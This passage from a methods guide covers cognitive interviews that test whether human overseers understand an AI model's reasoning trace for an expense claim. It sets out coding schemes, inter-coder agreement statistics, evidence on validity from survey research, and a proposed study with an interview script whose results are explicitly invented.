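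The team measures agreement after both coders have finished and before they discuss their differences. If they can't settle one, a third person decides. The team should keep the original codes, because the final ones won't show where the coders disagreed.

### Six codes for overseers

The table lists a short set of proposed codes. The confidence example refers to the invoice trace, in which the model wrote that the supplier "should be verified by now". The other examples refer to the expense claim.

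| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text misread | The overseer gets wrong what the trace says about something | "The manager confirmed the 480 dollars." |
| Step's role misjudged | She gives a step more or less influence than the experiments found | "It passed because it was under the limit." |
| Model's confidence misjudged | She takes a tentative statement as settled, or the reverse | "It knew the supplier had been checked." |
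| Something supplied | She adds something the trace never mentions | "It ran the usual fraud checks." |
| Correct | Her claim matches the key | "The note said what the purchase was for." |
| Cannot tell | The coder can't decide what she meant, or she says she doesn't know | "The manager signed it off." |

Some remarks could fit two codes, so the coders need rules for choosing between them. The overseer who says that the manager confirmed the amount has added a fact, but to a note that the trace mentions, so the coder marks the text as misread. The confidence code takes priority when the mistake is about how firmly the trace states something. This code covers only the wording, because the key has no measure of how sure the model was.

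A mistake can also show up at a different step from the one where it began. Conrad and colleagues describe a survey respondent who misunderstands a question and so attempts a needlessly hard task. He complains about the difficulty, but the remedy is clearer wording. An overseer might similarly say, "It passed because the manager confirmed the amount." She understands that the note mattered but has misread what it said. If the coder recorded a mistake about the note's role, the team would try to fix the wrong thing.

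"Cannot tell" covers two situations, and the coder should note which one applies. In the first, an overseer says she doesn't know why the claim passed, which isn't a misreading but doesn't show that she understood it either. In the second, the team has no experimental evidence about influence, so the same reply is correct. The coder notes separately if an overseer doesn't know the company's rule about amounts.

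Coders need practice before they start. In *From Impressions to Data*, Conrad and Blair had trainees for an earlier coding scheme invent an example of every category and revise it after feedback from experienced colleagues, usually over two or three rounds. Coders of the overseer transcripts could do the same with traces that the study doesn't use.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders will agree on some replies by chance, especially if most replies are correct. Kappa measures how much they agree beyond chance. For simplicity, suppose two coders judge the same 100 replies using only the codes "misreading" and "correct".

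| | Second coder: misreading | Second coder: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: misreading | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| First coder: correct | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 15 misreadings and 65 correct readings, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each coder finds a misreading in a quarter of the replies. If they had handed out their codes at random in those proportions, the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, would be

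*p*ₑ = 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625

Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

So with 80% agreement, the coders reached a little less than half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Their disagreements also affect the findings, because both coders see a misreading in 15 replies and at least one does in 35. The team could therefore report a rate of 15% or 35% from the same interviews.

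Kappa falls when misreadings are rare. If the coders had agreed on 2 misreadings and 78 correct readings, and again split the other 20 evenly, they would still have agreed 80% of the time, but kappa would have been only 0.05. A study of skilled overseers can therefore have a low kappa even if its coders disagree no more often than coders in other studies.

Kappa also doesn't show whether one coder is stricter than the other. If the first coder had called all 20 disputed replies misreadings and the second had called them all correct, kappa would have risen slightly, to 0.49, even though the first coder would have counted 35 misreadings and the second 15. A team should publish the whole table so that readers can see such differences.

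A kappa from 100 replies is also imprecise. Its margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √( *p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ)/*n* ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

which gives 0.21 here, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.68. With 400 replies the margin halves. It will be wider than the formula suggests if each overseer contributes several replies, because one person's replies tend to resemble each other.

### Forty interviews and four coders

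Coders of ordinary cognitive interviews have agreed much less than this example might suggest. In the experiment on conditional probes, Conrad and Blair had eight interviewers conduct five interviews each, using 49 survey questions on subjects such as nutrition, health care and computer use. Four were experienced and used their normal methods, which the researchers call conventional. The other four were junior staff who learned in a two-day course to probe only after a respondent showed a sign of difficulty.

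Four coders then listened to all 40 recordings. For every question in every interview, they decided whether the respondent had a problem and, if so, which of 12 types it was. The researchers compared the coders with each other and with the interviewers' own judgements.

| Average kappa | Conventional interviews | Conditional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a problem? Interviewer and coder | 0.24 | 0.38 |
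| Was there a problem? Two coders | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| What type? Interviewer and coder | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| What type? Two coders | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The second pair of rows covers only cases where both people saw a problem. In those cases, they agreed better about the type of problem than they had about whether there was one. The complexity of the scheme therefore can't explain the low figures in the first two rows, which measure agreement on a simple yes or no.

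The number of problems depended heavily on how many coders had to agree. There were 0.42 problems per question counting those found by at least one coder, 0.09 counting those found by at least two, 0.02 by at least three, and 0.004 by all four. In a 49-question interview, that is about 21 problems if one coder is enough, but only one problem in every five interviews if all four must agree.

The counts fall so steeply that the coders probably had to agree on the type of problem as well. If they only had to agree that there was a problem, the counts would imply a kappa of about 0.05, far below the 0.27 and 0.36 in the table. A team studying overseers should report both how often coders agree that someone misread a trace and how often they agree on the type of misreading, because they may agree on the first but not the second.

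### Technique or experience

The higher agreement for conditional probes might be due to differences in the interviewers' experience rather than the probes. Three of the four conventional interviewers had doctorates in psychology and all four had more than five years' experience, while three of the four junior interviewers, who used the conditional probes, had only bachelor's degrees. Conrad and Blair would have liked to test all four combinations of technique and experience, but they doubted that experienced interviewers could unlearn their habits, and they couldn't define the conventional method well enough to teach it.

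The junior interviewers had also learned the same definitions of a problem as the coders, which might have raised agreement between the two groups. Conrad and Blair answer that two coders, who shared all of that training, agreed no better about the conventional interviews than an interviewer and a coder did. This is a fair reply about training, but it doesn't rule out that experienced interviewers' conversations are harder to code for some reason besides their probes.

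The comparison between pairs of coders is fairer because the same four people judged both sets of interviews. Conditional probes had a smaller advantage in that comparison, and chance could more easily explain it (p = 0.077, compared with 0.001 in the comparison between interviewers and coders).

The transcripts suggest how probing might make coding harder. The conventional interviewers probed 4.2 times as often as the junior group, and 36% of their probes asked about the meaning of a term that had caused no visible trouble, compared with 5% of the junior group's. In one interview, a respondent sensibly explained what a question about police and domestic violence meant, and the interviewer then asked what "just a family matter" meant to him or her. If someone struggles to define a phrase after using it without difficulty, listeners may disagree about whether the probe uncovered a problem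 or created one.

Blair and Conrad (2009) report in *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews* that, in both groups, interviewers who probed beyond what the respondent had said tended to see problems that most of the judges rejected. If the groups were again senior and junior interviewers, experience alone can't explain this pattern. But the interviewers chose when to probe, so they may have probed more in conversations that were already unclear.

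The 2009 paper may well describe the same 40 interviews, so it should not count as independent confirmation. It compares the same two ways of probing, again with judges who listened to every interview, and Conrad later cited the two papers together for a single analysis of how interviewers and respondents interact.

Interviewers also seem to judge their own interviews too generously. Garas and colleagues compared the interviewers' written reports with the decisions of four judges in the 55 cases where respondents described a problem after a probe.

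| Share of cases accepted as problems | After a sign of difficulty | With no such sign |
|---|---|---|
| By the interviewer | 76% | 62% |
| By at least two of the four judges | 55% | 27% |
| By all four judges | 3% | 0% |

An interviewer who has just spent an hour looking for misreadings should therefore not be the only person who decides whether she found any.

In *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, the judges often disagreed about individual remarks but reached fairly consistent conclusions about which questions most needed repair. The same might hold for traces. Two coders could disagree about which overseers misread the manager's note, yet both find far more misreadings there than at the step about the limit. The team could then be confident about which step to display more clearly, but not about which overseers to retrain. Confidence about the step would still depend on the probes,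 because a leading question about the note would produce false alarms there for both coders.

### What an answer key could change

A coder in a survey pretest has to decide what the respondent meant and whether that is a problem. An answer key should make the second decision much easier. Conrad says in his slides that if a question has an intended interpretation, deviations from it are problems.

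The key doesn't help with the first decision. If the interviewer asks what the overseer meant by "signed it off" and she answers, "Well, he'd agreed it," one coder may take "it" to mean the amount and the other the client visit. Both coders have the same key, which clearly records that the note gave only the purpose, but they disagree about what she meant. Better follow-up questions would help more than a longer key.

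Survey researchers have tried giving coders something close to an answer key. In the study Conrad and Blair describe in *From Impressions to Data*, two interviewers each held ten interviews about a 50-question survey on jobs and skills, then coded their own recordings for problems. They then reviewed their codes using notes on what the survey's author had meant by the first 39 questions. One interviewer added seven problems, while the other added one, removed nine and recoded four.

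So knowing the intended meaning let the coders find problems they had missed and rule out false alarms. But the researchers did not report whether the two coders agreed more afterwards, which a team planning an overseer study would want to know. When two people coded the same recordings, apparently without the notes, 77% or 78% of the problems they found matched, whether or not one of them had conducted the interviews. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so they aren't comparable with a kappa.

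The notes also showed that an author can be vague on purpose. One question asked how long people had been employed at their current job, and the coders didn't know whether to leave out time away, such as maternity leave. The author only wanted to separate experienced workers from newer ones, so either interpretation would do. An answer key for a trace should also list the differences that don't matter. Otherwise, one coder will mark an overseer down for saying that the model "accepted" the note and another won't.

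Coders can reach much higher agreement when their categories are narrow. In the 2025 experiment on directive probes, Conrad and colleagues assigned each reply one of five codes, such as accepting or rejecting a particular interpretation. One of the researchers developed the codes from 16 transcripts. Two coders then coded each interview independently and reached a kappa of 0.83 before they settled their differences.

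That is encouraging for a scheme that compares replies with a written interpretation, but coding overseers' replies would be harder. More than half of the interviews used directive probes, which many people answered with just yes or no, and an overseer's account of a trace is seldom that simple.

High agreement doesn't make the codes true, either. The coders in that experiment could agree perfectly on who had said yes to an interpretation, although a large share of those people had probably never held it. Agreement shows that two coders understood a reply the same way, but they can't tell from a transcript whether the overseer would have read the trace as her reply suggests during her normal work.

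Nobody appears to have tested whether an answer key makes coders agree more about overseers' misreadings. A team could test this by giving the same transcripts to several pairs of coders and randomly choosing which pairs receive the key. Each coder should work under only one condition, because having seen the key could influence their later coding without it. Coders without the key would still need the trace and the code definitions. Otherwise, the comparison would show only that people code badly when they don't know what the overseer was reading.

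### Coding by software

Conrad and Blair describe a 1993 computer system by Bolton that searched transcribed interviews for keywords and other cues to particular kinds of problem. The system applied the same rules every time, but Conrad and Blair objected that it left out subtle judgements that only people could make with the technology of the day. A keyword search would find "confirmed" in both "the manager confirmed it" and "I can't see that anyone confirmed it", but it would need another rule to tell them apart.

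Language models can take that context into account, so the old objection is weaker now. There is still reason to check their work. Human coders often disagreed with the categories that Barari and colleagues' chatbot chose for survey answers, though that chatbot had no answer key.

A team that wants to use a model as a coder should first have two people code a set of transcripts, then have the model code the same set with the same units, definitions and key, but without seeing their codes. If the model's kappa with each person is about as high as their kappa with each other, it may be able to code some of the remaining transcripts. The team should check rare codes separately, since a model could do well overall by marking nearly everything as correct. Running one model twice doesn't provide a second coder, because both runs are likely to make the same mistakes.

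### What to report

Reports of cognitive interviews often leave out details that readers need to judge the results. Boeije and Willis (2013) address this in *The Cognitive Interviewing Reporting Framework (CIRF)* with a checklist based on existing ones for qualitative research. Its ten headings run from the study's objectives, design and ethics to its limitations and the format of the report. The table pairs some of the checklist's items with details that an overseer study should add.

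| Heading | What the checklist asks for | What to add for overseers (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant selection | Who took part, and whether they suited the objectives | Their experience with the task and with reasoning traces |
| Data collection | Who interviewed, how they trained, and whether the protocol changed | The exact probes, and what the interviewers knew of the answer key |
| Data analysis | How raw data became categories, and whether more than one researcher repeated the analysis | The codes with their boundary rules, and both coders' original results |
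| Findings | What people did with each item, and how the results differed between them | Misreadings at each step, counted with one coder and with both |
| Limitations | How far the findings apply to other people and settings | Which parts of the key had no experimental evidence |
| Report format | Study documents that others can inspect | The traces, the key and a log of every change to it |

Three research groups tried the framework on their own studies. Willis and Boeije (2013), in *Reflections on the Cognitive Interviewing Reporting Framework*, conclude that the framework led to fuller descriptions, but that the reports tended to state what the researchers had done without justifying it.

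Researchers can complete the checklist without giving reasons. In the copy completed for one published study, the entries on reliability and note-taking both refer to the same single line of the manuscript. In an overseer study, one line might say that two researchers coded the transcripts and resolved their differences by discussion. A reader would not learn how many differences there were, whether one coder was stricter, or whether the finding that the manager's note was misread depended on one person's judgement.

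## Whether problems found in interviews are real

If two coders independently decide that an overseer misread the manager's note, their finding is reliable, meaning that someone who repeated the work would probably reach it too. The finding is valid only if she had actually misunderstood the note when she released the payment, so both coders can be wrong even when they agree. Poor agreement limits the findings' validity, because when two coders disagree at least one of them is wrong.

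Survey researchers have tested the validity of cognitive interviews since the 1990s, with conflicting results. Those interviews were about questionnaires, so the results can only suggest what to expect from interviews about reasoning traces.

### What would count as proof

Conrad and Blair describe several ways to define a real problem. The strictest counts a problem as real only if it leads to incorrect answers in the actual survey. Researchers can also ask how likely the problem is to occur in any given interview, or how large an error it produces. They can judge a repair by testing the revised question to see whether the problem comes back.

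The table turns these ideas into three kinds of proof, with proposed counterparts for overseers.

| Proof | In a survey | For overseers (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| The problem recurs | Respondents in the field have the same problem | Overseers at their desks act as if they held the same misreading |
| It does damage | Answers conflict with records | Overseers who hold it release more payments that they should have held |
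| A repair helps | A reworded question gets more accurate answers | A clearer display leads to better decisions |

A misreading can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, many overseers might misread the manager's note but do no damage if their training leads them to hold claims that lack receipts.

### Difficulties that the interview creates

Sometimes the interview itself causes a problem, which then doesn't recur elsewhere. Presser, Rothgeb and colleagues (2004), in *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questionnaires*, describe a study by Paul Beatty of interviews at the US National Center for Health Statistics. Interviewees had considerable difficulty with a series of health questions that had caused no apparent trouble in a continuing survey. This difficulty could easily have been taken for a hidden flaw in the questions.

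Beatty re-examined the transcripts and found that people had little difficulty choosing an answer when the interviewer's probes directed them back to the question, but considerable difficulty when the probes asked them to elaborate. This could have been because interviewers asked for more detail when someone was already struggling, but people had minimal difficulty in a further round, when interviewers saved those probes until the end of the questionnaire. Some still expressed reservations about their answers afterwards, so the questions weren't faultless.

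An overseer could likewise start to doubt a sound claim if an interviewer keeps asking her to say more about it. Beatty's result is another reason to let her decide before the interviewer starts probing.

### Different methods and different teams

If the problems are real, we might expect different methods to find many of the same ones. Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), in *Evaluating Survey Questions*, review the studies that have compared methods. Presser and Blair (1994) compared cognitive interviews with expert panels, conventional pretests (in which interviewers try out the questionnaire and report back) and behaviour coding (in which researchers count events in ordinary survey interviews, such as requests for clarification). Conventional pretests and behaviour coding found the most problems for interviewers, while expert panels and cognitive interviews found the most problems for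 data analysis. When the researchers repeated each method, cognitive interviews gave less consistent results than expert panels or behaviour coding.

Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth (2001) had three organisations each apply three methods to three questionnaires. Cognitive interviews and informal expert reviews found similar numbers of problems, but in different questions.

DeMaio and Landreth (2004) compared three organisations that each tested the same questionnaire with cognitive interviews, conducted in their usual way. Each organisation had two interviewers who held five interviews apiece, and it then reported the problems it found and wrote a revised questionnaire. Three experts also reviewed the original. According to Presser and colleagues, the organisations mostly reported different problems. The one that found the fewest also agreed least with the experts, and it was the only one that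 hadn't reviewed its recordings.

The three organisations' findings overlapped more for the clearest faults. Yan and colleagues note that all three found problems with most of the questions in which at least two experts had seen the same specific problem. But when a fourth organisation interviewed people about the original questionnaire and the three revisions, only one revision had fewer problems than the original. Presser and colleagues say that in the same test no organisation was consistently better or worse than the others. Both accounts suggest that a team can find problems and still fail to fix them.

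Each method may find real problems that the others miss, so disagreement between methods doesn't prove that the problems are imaginary. In a 2005 study by Jansen and Hak, interviews that combined thinking aloud with later probes found more problems than an expert review, including unexpected ones among people with unusual drinking patterns. An expert in payment rules might similarly fail to foresee how someone who handles only travel claims would read "client visit". Agreement between methods doesn't prove that a problem is real either, because experts and interviewers can share a mistaken idea of what confuses people.

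### Predictions and repairs in the field

A more direct test is to use the interviews to predict what will happen in a survey. According to Conrad and Blair, Willis and Schechter (1997) did this for five questions, predicting both problems and the absence of problems. In several field tests, one sample answered the original wording and another a version revised after the interviews. The predictions held for four questions and partly for the fifth.

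That is encouraging, but five questions is a small sample. If each prediction had an even chance of being right, at least four of the five would be right about 19% of the time. A difference in answers between the two versions also does not by itself show which answers were more accurate.

Conrad and Blair also object that the revisions may have owed much to the skill of whoever wrote them. An experienced designer can improve a vague question without knowing exactly how people misunderstand it. To separate the effect of the interviews from that of skill, researchers could give the same questions to designers of similar skill, show the interview findings to only some of them, and compare the revisions.

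Forsyth, Rothgeb and Willis (2004) tested the questions from the 2001 comparison in a telephone survey that randomly assigned people to the original or revised wording. Yan and colleagues summarise the results. Questions that the pretests had rated as hard for respondents caused many problems in the survey, and questions with recall or sensitivity problems went unanswered more often. With the revised wording, missing answers and the problems found by behaviour coding fell, but not significantly. The survey's interviewers thought the revised questions caused significantly fewer problems for respondents but more for interviewers. The pretests had used expert review and a formal checklist as well as cognitive interviews, so this study can't show how much the interviews contributed.

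Fowler (2004) also combined interviews with randomised comparisons. In six case studies, he used cognitive interviews to find a problem and propose a remedy, then used behaviour coding to compare the original and revised questions. He suggests judging a revision by whether the answers change, whether they agree better with an outside standard, and whether people find the question easier to use. Better agreement with an outside standard is the most convincing evidence and usually the hardest to get. Six illustrative cases can't show how often interviews lead to successful repairs.

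A team that redesigns the expense trace display faces the same difficulty. Suppose the new display highlights the manager's note, shortens the trace and moves the rules beside it, and overseers then make better decisions. The improvement might have nothing to do with the misreading found in the interviews. Presser and colleagues report Roger Tourangeau's argument that an experiment comparing packages of changes can estimate their combined effect but not the effect of each change. He recommends factorial designs, which vary the changes separately and in combination. Here, the team would need a version that changed only the display of the note.

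### Comparing interview findings with accuracy

Yan and colleagues tested whether the questions that caused problems in interviews were the ones that measured poorly. They wrote five sets of three questions, each set on one topic, such as helpful neighbours or concern about diet. Five experienced interviewers held 45 cognitive interviews, in which each respondent answered one question from every set. The researchers counted a question as causing a problem only if both the interviewer and an observer behind a one-way mirror thought it did. Four experts also rated the questions.

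The researchers then put the questions into web surveys of 3,000 and 2,410 people and measured each question's validity by how closely its answers were related to answers on a connected subject. For example, people who care about their diet should tend to favour maintaining a healthy diet. If one of the diet questions predicts this better than the other two, it is probably a better measure of concern about diet.

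Questions that caused more problems in the interviews had lower validity, with a correlation of −0.56. Adjusting for differences between topics strengthened the correlation to −0.72. The experts were worse at identifying questions with low validity, since the questions they criticised most were, if anything, slightly more valid.

The result depends heavily on one topic, diet. Of the three diet questions, 60% of people in the interviews had a problem with the one that used a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 13% and 0% for the other two, and it also had the lowest validity. Without these three questions, the adjusted correlation, recalculated from the published figures, weakens to about −0.37, which could easily be chance with only 12 questions.

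Yan and colleagues also deliberately wrote a worse question for two of the topics. The interviews identified the worse question about neighbours, but only because six people had trouble with it, compared with four and three for the other versions. Neither the interviews nor any of the other methods identified the worse question about reading habits.

*A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions* (Maitland, 2015) reports a stricter test, using questions from record-check studies, in which researchers compared people's answers with records. The table shows how much of the difference in accuracy between questions each method could explain.

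| Method | Share of the difference explained |
|---|---|
| Cognitive interviews alone | 7% |
| Formal checklist alone | 10% |
| Expert review alone | 36% |
| Expert review and cognitive interviews | 41% |
| All three | 41% |

This nearly reverses the earlier ranking. Yan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.56, which on the same scale means interviews explained about 31% of the differences in validity, while the experts' judgments correlated slightly with validity in the wrong direction. The two studies used different questions and different standards. Records are the better standard where they exist, because two survey answers can be related for the wrong reasons. For instance, somebody who wants to appear healthy may exaggerate on both diet questions. But records exist mainly for facts, and people can understand a question about a fact and still get it wrong because they have forgotten.

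Noise probably also explains some of the conflict. Yan and colleagues looked at the three interviewers who had each done at least seven interviews, and compared how often they found a problem with each question. The correlations between interviewers were only 0.14 to 0.33. Low correlations were likely because each interviewer had asked most questions only a few times, but a measure this unreliable can't predict anything very accurately.

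Maitland also compared how well the methods predicted trouble in a survey of 88 questions. Cognitive interviews predicted missing answers best and were among the best at predicting requests for clarification. Maitland concludes that good predictions usually require several methods, but that direct observation isn't always necessary to find a problem.

### What carries over to overseers

One argument for using cognitive interviews with overseers is that they mostly find problems of meaning, and misreading a trace is a problem of that kind. In Conrad and Blair's 40 interviews, the interviewers reported, for each question, an average of 0.24 problems with the meaning of words or the logic of the question, compared with 0.06 problems with time periods, memory or arithmetic.

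But finding many comprehension problems doesn't mean finding them accurately. Yan and colleagues checked whether experts and cognitive interviewers saw the same types of problem in the same questions. The two groups agreed closely about recall problems (a correlation of 0.86) but not at all about comprehension problems (−0.09). In Maitland's survey, recall problems found in interviews helped predict missing and inadequate answers, whereas problems with meaning helped predict only requests for clarification.

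This pattern makes sense if people usually notice when they can't remember something but not when they have misunderstood. Most field checks measure visible trouble, such as pauses and missing answers, so they can't confirm the confident misreadings that matter most in oversight. Records could confirm some of these misreadings, but the interviews did worst when checked against records.

Researchers can check an overseer's interview answers against outside evidence by giving her a prediction test and seeing whether her forecasts fit the belief she reported. Many surveys lack such a check. For example, no record can show how somebody really feels about skim milk.

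There are also good reasons to expect worse results with traces. Yan and colleagues tested questions that were mostly a sentence or two long and about everyday life. A trace can run for pages, use specialised terms and return to the same point several times. The interviewer can ask about only some of it, and an overseer may not remember which step gave her an idea.

The answer key can also be wrong, because a step's influence depends on the model's computation, and the team can only estimate that influence from experiments. If the experiments wrongly show that the limit had no effect, the coder will record a misreading for every overseer who correctly gives it some weight. Better probes wouldn't correct this error, because the interview would already have captured the overseers' beliefs accurately.

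Time pressure probably makes the biggest practical difference. An overseer discussing one claim with an interviewer may read it much more carefully than they would read the fortieth claim of a morning at work, so interviews could miss misreadings that are common on the job. Setting a realistic time limit and including the claim in a long batch would help, but the overseer would still know that someone was going to ask about it.

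The survey studies also judge a question by pooling many people's replies, so they give little support for judging a particular overseer from one interview.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A single figure for accuracy would hide the difference between missing a misreading and inventing one. Medical researchers describe the accuracy of a diagnostic test with two figures, and both apply to interviews:

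- Sensitivity is the proportion of people with a misreading in whom the interview detects it.
- Specificity is the proportion of people without the misreading in whom the interview correctly records none.

Sensitivity is *d*, the detection probability in the formula for choosing the number of interviews. That formula omits specificity because it assumes there are no false alarms.

Suppose 20 of 100 overseers believe that the manager confirmed the amount. An interview with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90% would give these results:

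| | Interview records the misreading | Interview does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the misreading | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Does not have it | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The team would report a rate of 18%, which is almost right only because the errors nearly cancel out. If it retrained those 18 overseers, it would include eight who didn't need retraining and leave out ten who did.

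In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the true proportion with the misreading, the share of recorded misreadings that are real is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

In the example, 0.10 / 0.18, or 56%, of recorded misreadings are real. If only 5% of overseers had the misreading, that share would fall to 21%, so about four out of five recorded misreadings would be false alarms even though the interview was no worse.

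A team that knows both figures can correct the rate it observes, *r*:

*p* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Here that gives 0.08 / 0.40, which recovers the true 20%. But the correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed specificity. If the team assumed a specificity of 95% when it was really 90%, it would calculate 29%.

The number of problems interviewers report doesn't show how many are real and how many are false alarms. In Conrad and Blair's experiment, interviewers who probed as they liked reported 1.5 times as many problems as those who waited for signs of difficulty before probing. They may have found more real problems, raised more false alarms, or both. Conrad and Blair say that only a measure of validity could have settled this clearly, and they didn't have one.

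### A study to measure them

No published study appears to have measured the sensitivity or specificity of cognitive interviews with overseers. To measure either, a team has to know what the overseers believe without relying on the interview.

The team can test how people understand a text by controlling what they read. It could prepare two versions of the expense trace, one stating that the manager's note confirms the 480 dollars and the other that it doesn't. It would randomly assign 100 people to each version and have them decide on the claim at normal working speed. An interviewer who can't see the trace and doesn't know which version each person read would then ask the usual probes. A coder who also doesn't know the version would judge whether each person believes that the manager confirmed the amount.

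The share of the first group in whom the coder detects this belief estimates the sensitivity, and the share of the second group in whom the coder doesn't detect it estimates the specificity. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about ten percentage points for a sensitivity near 50% and six for a specificity near 90%.

These estimates would have predictable faults. Some people will skim past the crucial sentence, so they won't hold the belief their version should have given them. But a belief that comes from a plain statement is probably easier to report than one from a hasty inference, so the sensitivity for natural misreadings could be lower than the study suggests.

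To check whether participants misread a step's influence, the team can use the original trace and compare interviews with prediction tests. A participant could predict one case correctly by luck, so each misreading needs several cases, such as different claims that are under the limit but have no note or receipt. Half of the participants should take the test before the interview and half after it, to show whether either affects the other's results. This study would have to be larger because the team can't assign people to misread the trace. If 20% misread it naturally, the team needs about 500 participants to find 100 who do.

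Latent class analysis estimates error rates from the pattern of agreement between several imperfect measures, without an outside standard. But it usually assumes that the measures' errors are unrelated among people who share the same true state. Interviews, quizzes and forecasts about a trace probably break that assumption, because an overseer who makes up a theory to answer one question may repeat it in answering the next.

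In a study by Yan and colleagues, the questions with the most problems in interviews had the lowest error rates according to latent class models. In an earlier study, they checked this kind of model by comparing graduates' answers about their academic history with university records. The models correctly identified the worst question, but their estimates of the error rates were often far off. A team could use such a model to decide which probe to examine first, but to estimate how often that probe is wrong, the team would need to test it on people whose beliefs are already known.

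## A complete study of overseers, worked through

Nobody has run the study proposed below, and all its results are invented. It would test whether the people who release expense payments understand why a model approved the 480-dollar claim, and whether an interview can identify those who don't.

Forty overseers from several offices take part. Before they arrive, the team writes the answer key, runs the experiments on the model and registers its analysis plan, as Levy and colleagues did before collecting their data. A team that could still change the pass mark after seeing the results might make the interview look more accurate than it is.

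Each overseer works through twelve claims at normal speed, with access to the claim files and company rules. Some of the claims are sound. The 480-dollar claim always comes last so that the interview can follow immediately, but nobody tells the overseers which claim the questions will be about. A computer randomly assigns half of the overseers to read silently and half to think aloud. Four interviewers each interview ten overseers, five from each group. In his CDC-based guide, Willis also prefers having several interviewers do a few interviews each to having one do them all, though he acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on this.

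### The order of the tasks

| Task | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide on the claim, silently or aloud | Nothing has drawn attention to any step yet |
| 2. Take the prediction test | The interviewer's questions could change the forecasts |
| 3. Answer open probes that name no step | The overseer's own words come before the interviewer's |
| 4. Paraphrase the reasoning with the text removed | She can't copy the trace, and the interviewer still hasn't named a step |
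| 5. Answer open probes about particular steps | These point to the note, so they would have given her material for the paraphrase |
| 6. Answer directive questions | She may agree with anything they suggest, so they must not affect earlier answers |

In an ordinary interview, questions about changed claims would come after the probes. They come earlier here because the team is using the forecasts to check the interview, and an overseer who has just discussed the note might forecast differently. But a changed claim with no note may make her think about the note for the first time. To limit this, the team also varies the amount and the receipt, and doesn't tell her whether her forecasts were right.

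### The prediction test

The test has eight changed claims, two of each kind in the table. The team runs the model 100 times on every claim and keeps only the claims on which the model makes the same decision at least 85 times.

| Changed claim | What the model usually does | Forecast from someone who thinks the limit decided |
|---|---|---|
| About 480 dollars, no receipt, no note | Refuses | Approve |
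| Under 100 dollars, no receipt, no note | Refuses | Approve |
| About 300 dollars, no receipt, a manager's note about a client visit | Approves | Approve |
| About 450 dollars, a receipt, no note | Approves | Approve |

To pass, an overseer must get at least three of the four refusals right and at least three of the four approvals. Someone who always gives the same answer will fail, and someone who guesses will pass about one time in ten.

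An overseer who knows the company's rules may predict what the model should do instead of what it will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) dealt with this by calling the model a "robot" and telling participants to predict its answer, not give their own. The 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered yes-or-no questions, first without seeing its explanation of its answer to the original question and then with it. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. Hong and Roth count the accuracy gain as an improvement, but with about 700 questions it could easily be due to chance.

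Accuracy depended much more on how the question had changed. Before seeing any explanation, participants were right 82% of the time when only a word such as "all" or "some" was different, and 36% of the time when the new question reversed an assumption. Some of them expected the model to repeat its original answer. An overseer who did this in the expense test would get every approval right and every refusal wrong, so the refusals are the main test of whether overseers understand the model's reasoning.

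Hong and Roth also asked for a written reason with each forecast. The expense test leaves this out because explaining one forecast could change the next, and the interview will collect the reasons anyway.

### The interviewer's script

The interviewers know the trace but haven't seen the results of the experiments on the model, so they can't hint at those results. They read the following script to everyone, except for the instructions that differ between groups. The opening, adapted from advice in Willis's guide, tells people that the interviewer didn't write the material and won't be hurt by criticism.

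Before the twelve claims:

> I'm trying to find out how well this display works for people who use it. I didn't design it, so don't worry about offending me. Your managers won't see your answers. Please decide whether to release or hold each payment, as you would at your desk.

To the silent group:

> Please read to yourself. I'll be here, but I won't say anything until you've finished.

To the think-aloud group, after a practice trace about choosing a train:

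> Say whatever comes into your head as you go. You don't need to explain it. If you go quiet, I'll remind you to keep talking.

QRCA Views' *Cognitive Interviewing 101* (2026), a guide for qualitative researchers, gives a similar instruction: "As you review these materials, please tell me everything you're thinking about." The script adds that no explanation is needed. The interviewer uses no prompts like those in the pretest by Warren and colleagues, whose moderator could ask silent participants why they had checked the evidence or felt confident. Such questions help improve a task, but here they would make the think-aloud group differ from the silent group in more than talking.

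Before the prediction test:

> Here are eight more claims. Tell me what the model will decide about each one, even if you think the model's decision would be wrong. I can't say whether your answers are right.

Open probes, with the 480-dollar claim and its trace back on the screen:

> What did you base your decision on?
>
> What would have had to be different for the model to refuse this claim?
>
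> Which steps, if any, could you remove without changing the model's decision?

Paraphrase, with the trace hidden:

> Tell me how the model got to its decision, as you'd tell a colleague who hasn't seen this claim. Anything else?

After she finishes, the interviewer shows the trace again:

> Is there anything you'd like to change?

Probes about particular steps:

> What part, if any, did the step about the limit play?<br>
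> What part, if any, did the step about the note play?<br>
> What can you learn about the manager's note from the trace?

If an answer is unclear, the interviewer repeats the overseer's own words and asks what she meant. If she gives a reason for the model's decision, the interviewer asks whether she thought of it while reading or is working it out now.

Directive questions:

> The last few questions need only a yes or no, and some may sound odd. When you made your decision, did you think that the manager had confirmed the 480 dollars? Did you think that the model had telephoned the employee?

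Nothing in the trace suggests a telephone call. The question about one is there because Conrad and colleagues found that people often accepted interpretations chosen to be unlikely. If ten of the 40 overseers say they thought the model had made a call, their "yes" to the question about the 480 dollars is also weak evidence of what they thought. Answers to directive questions never count as misreadings in the main results.

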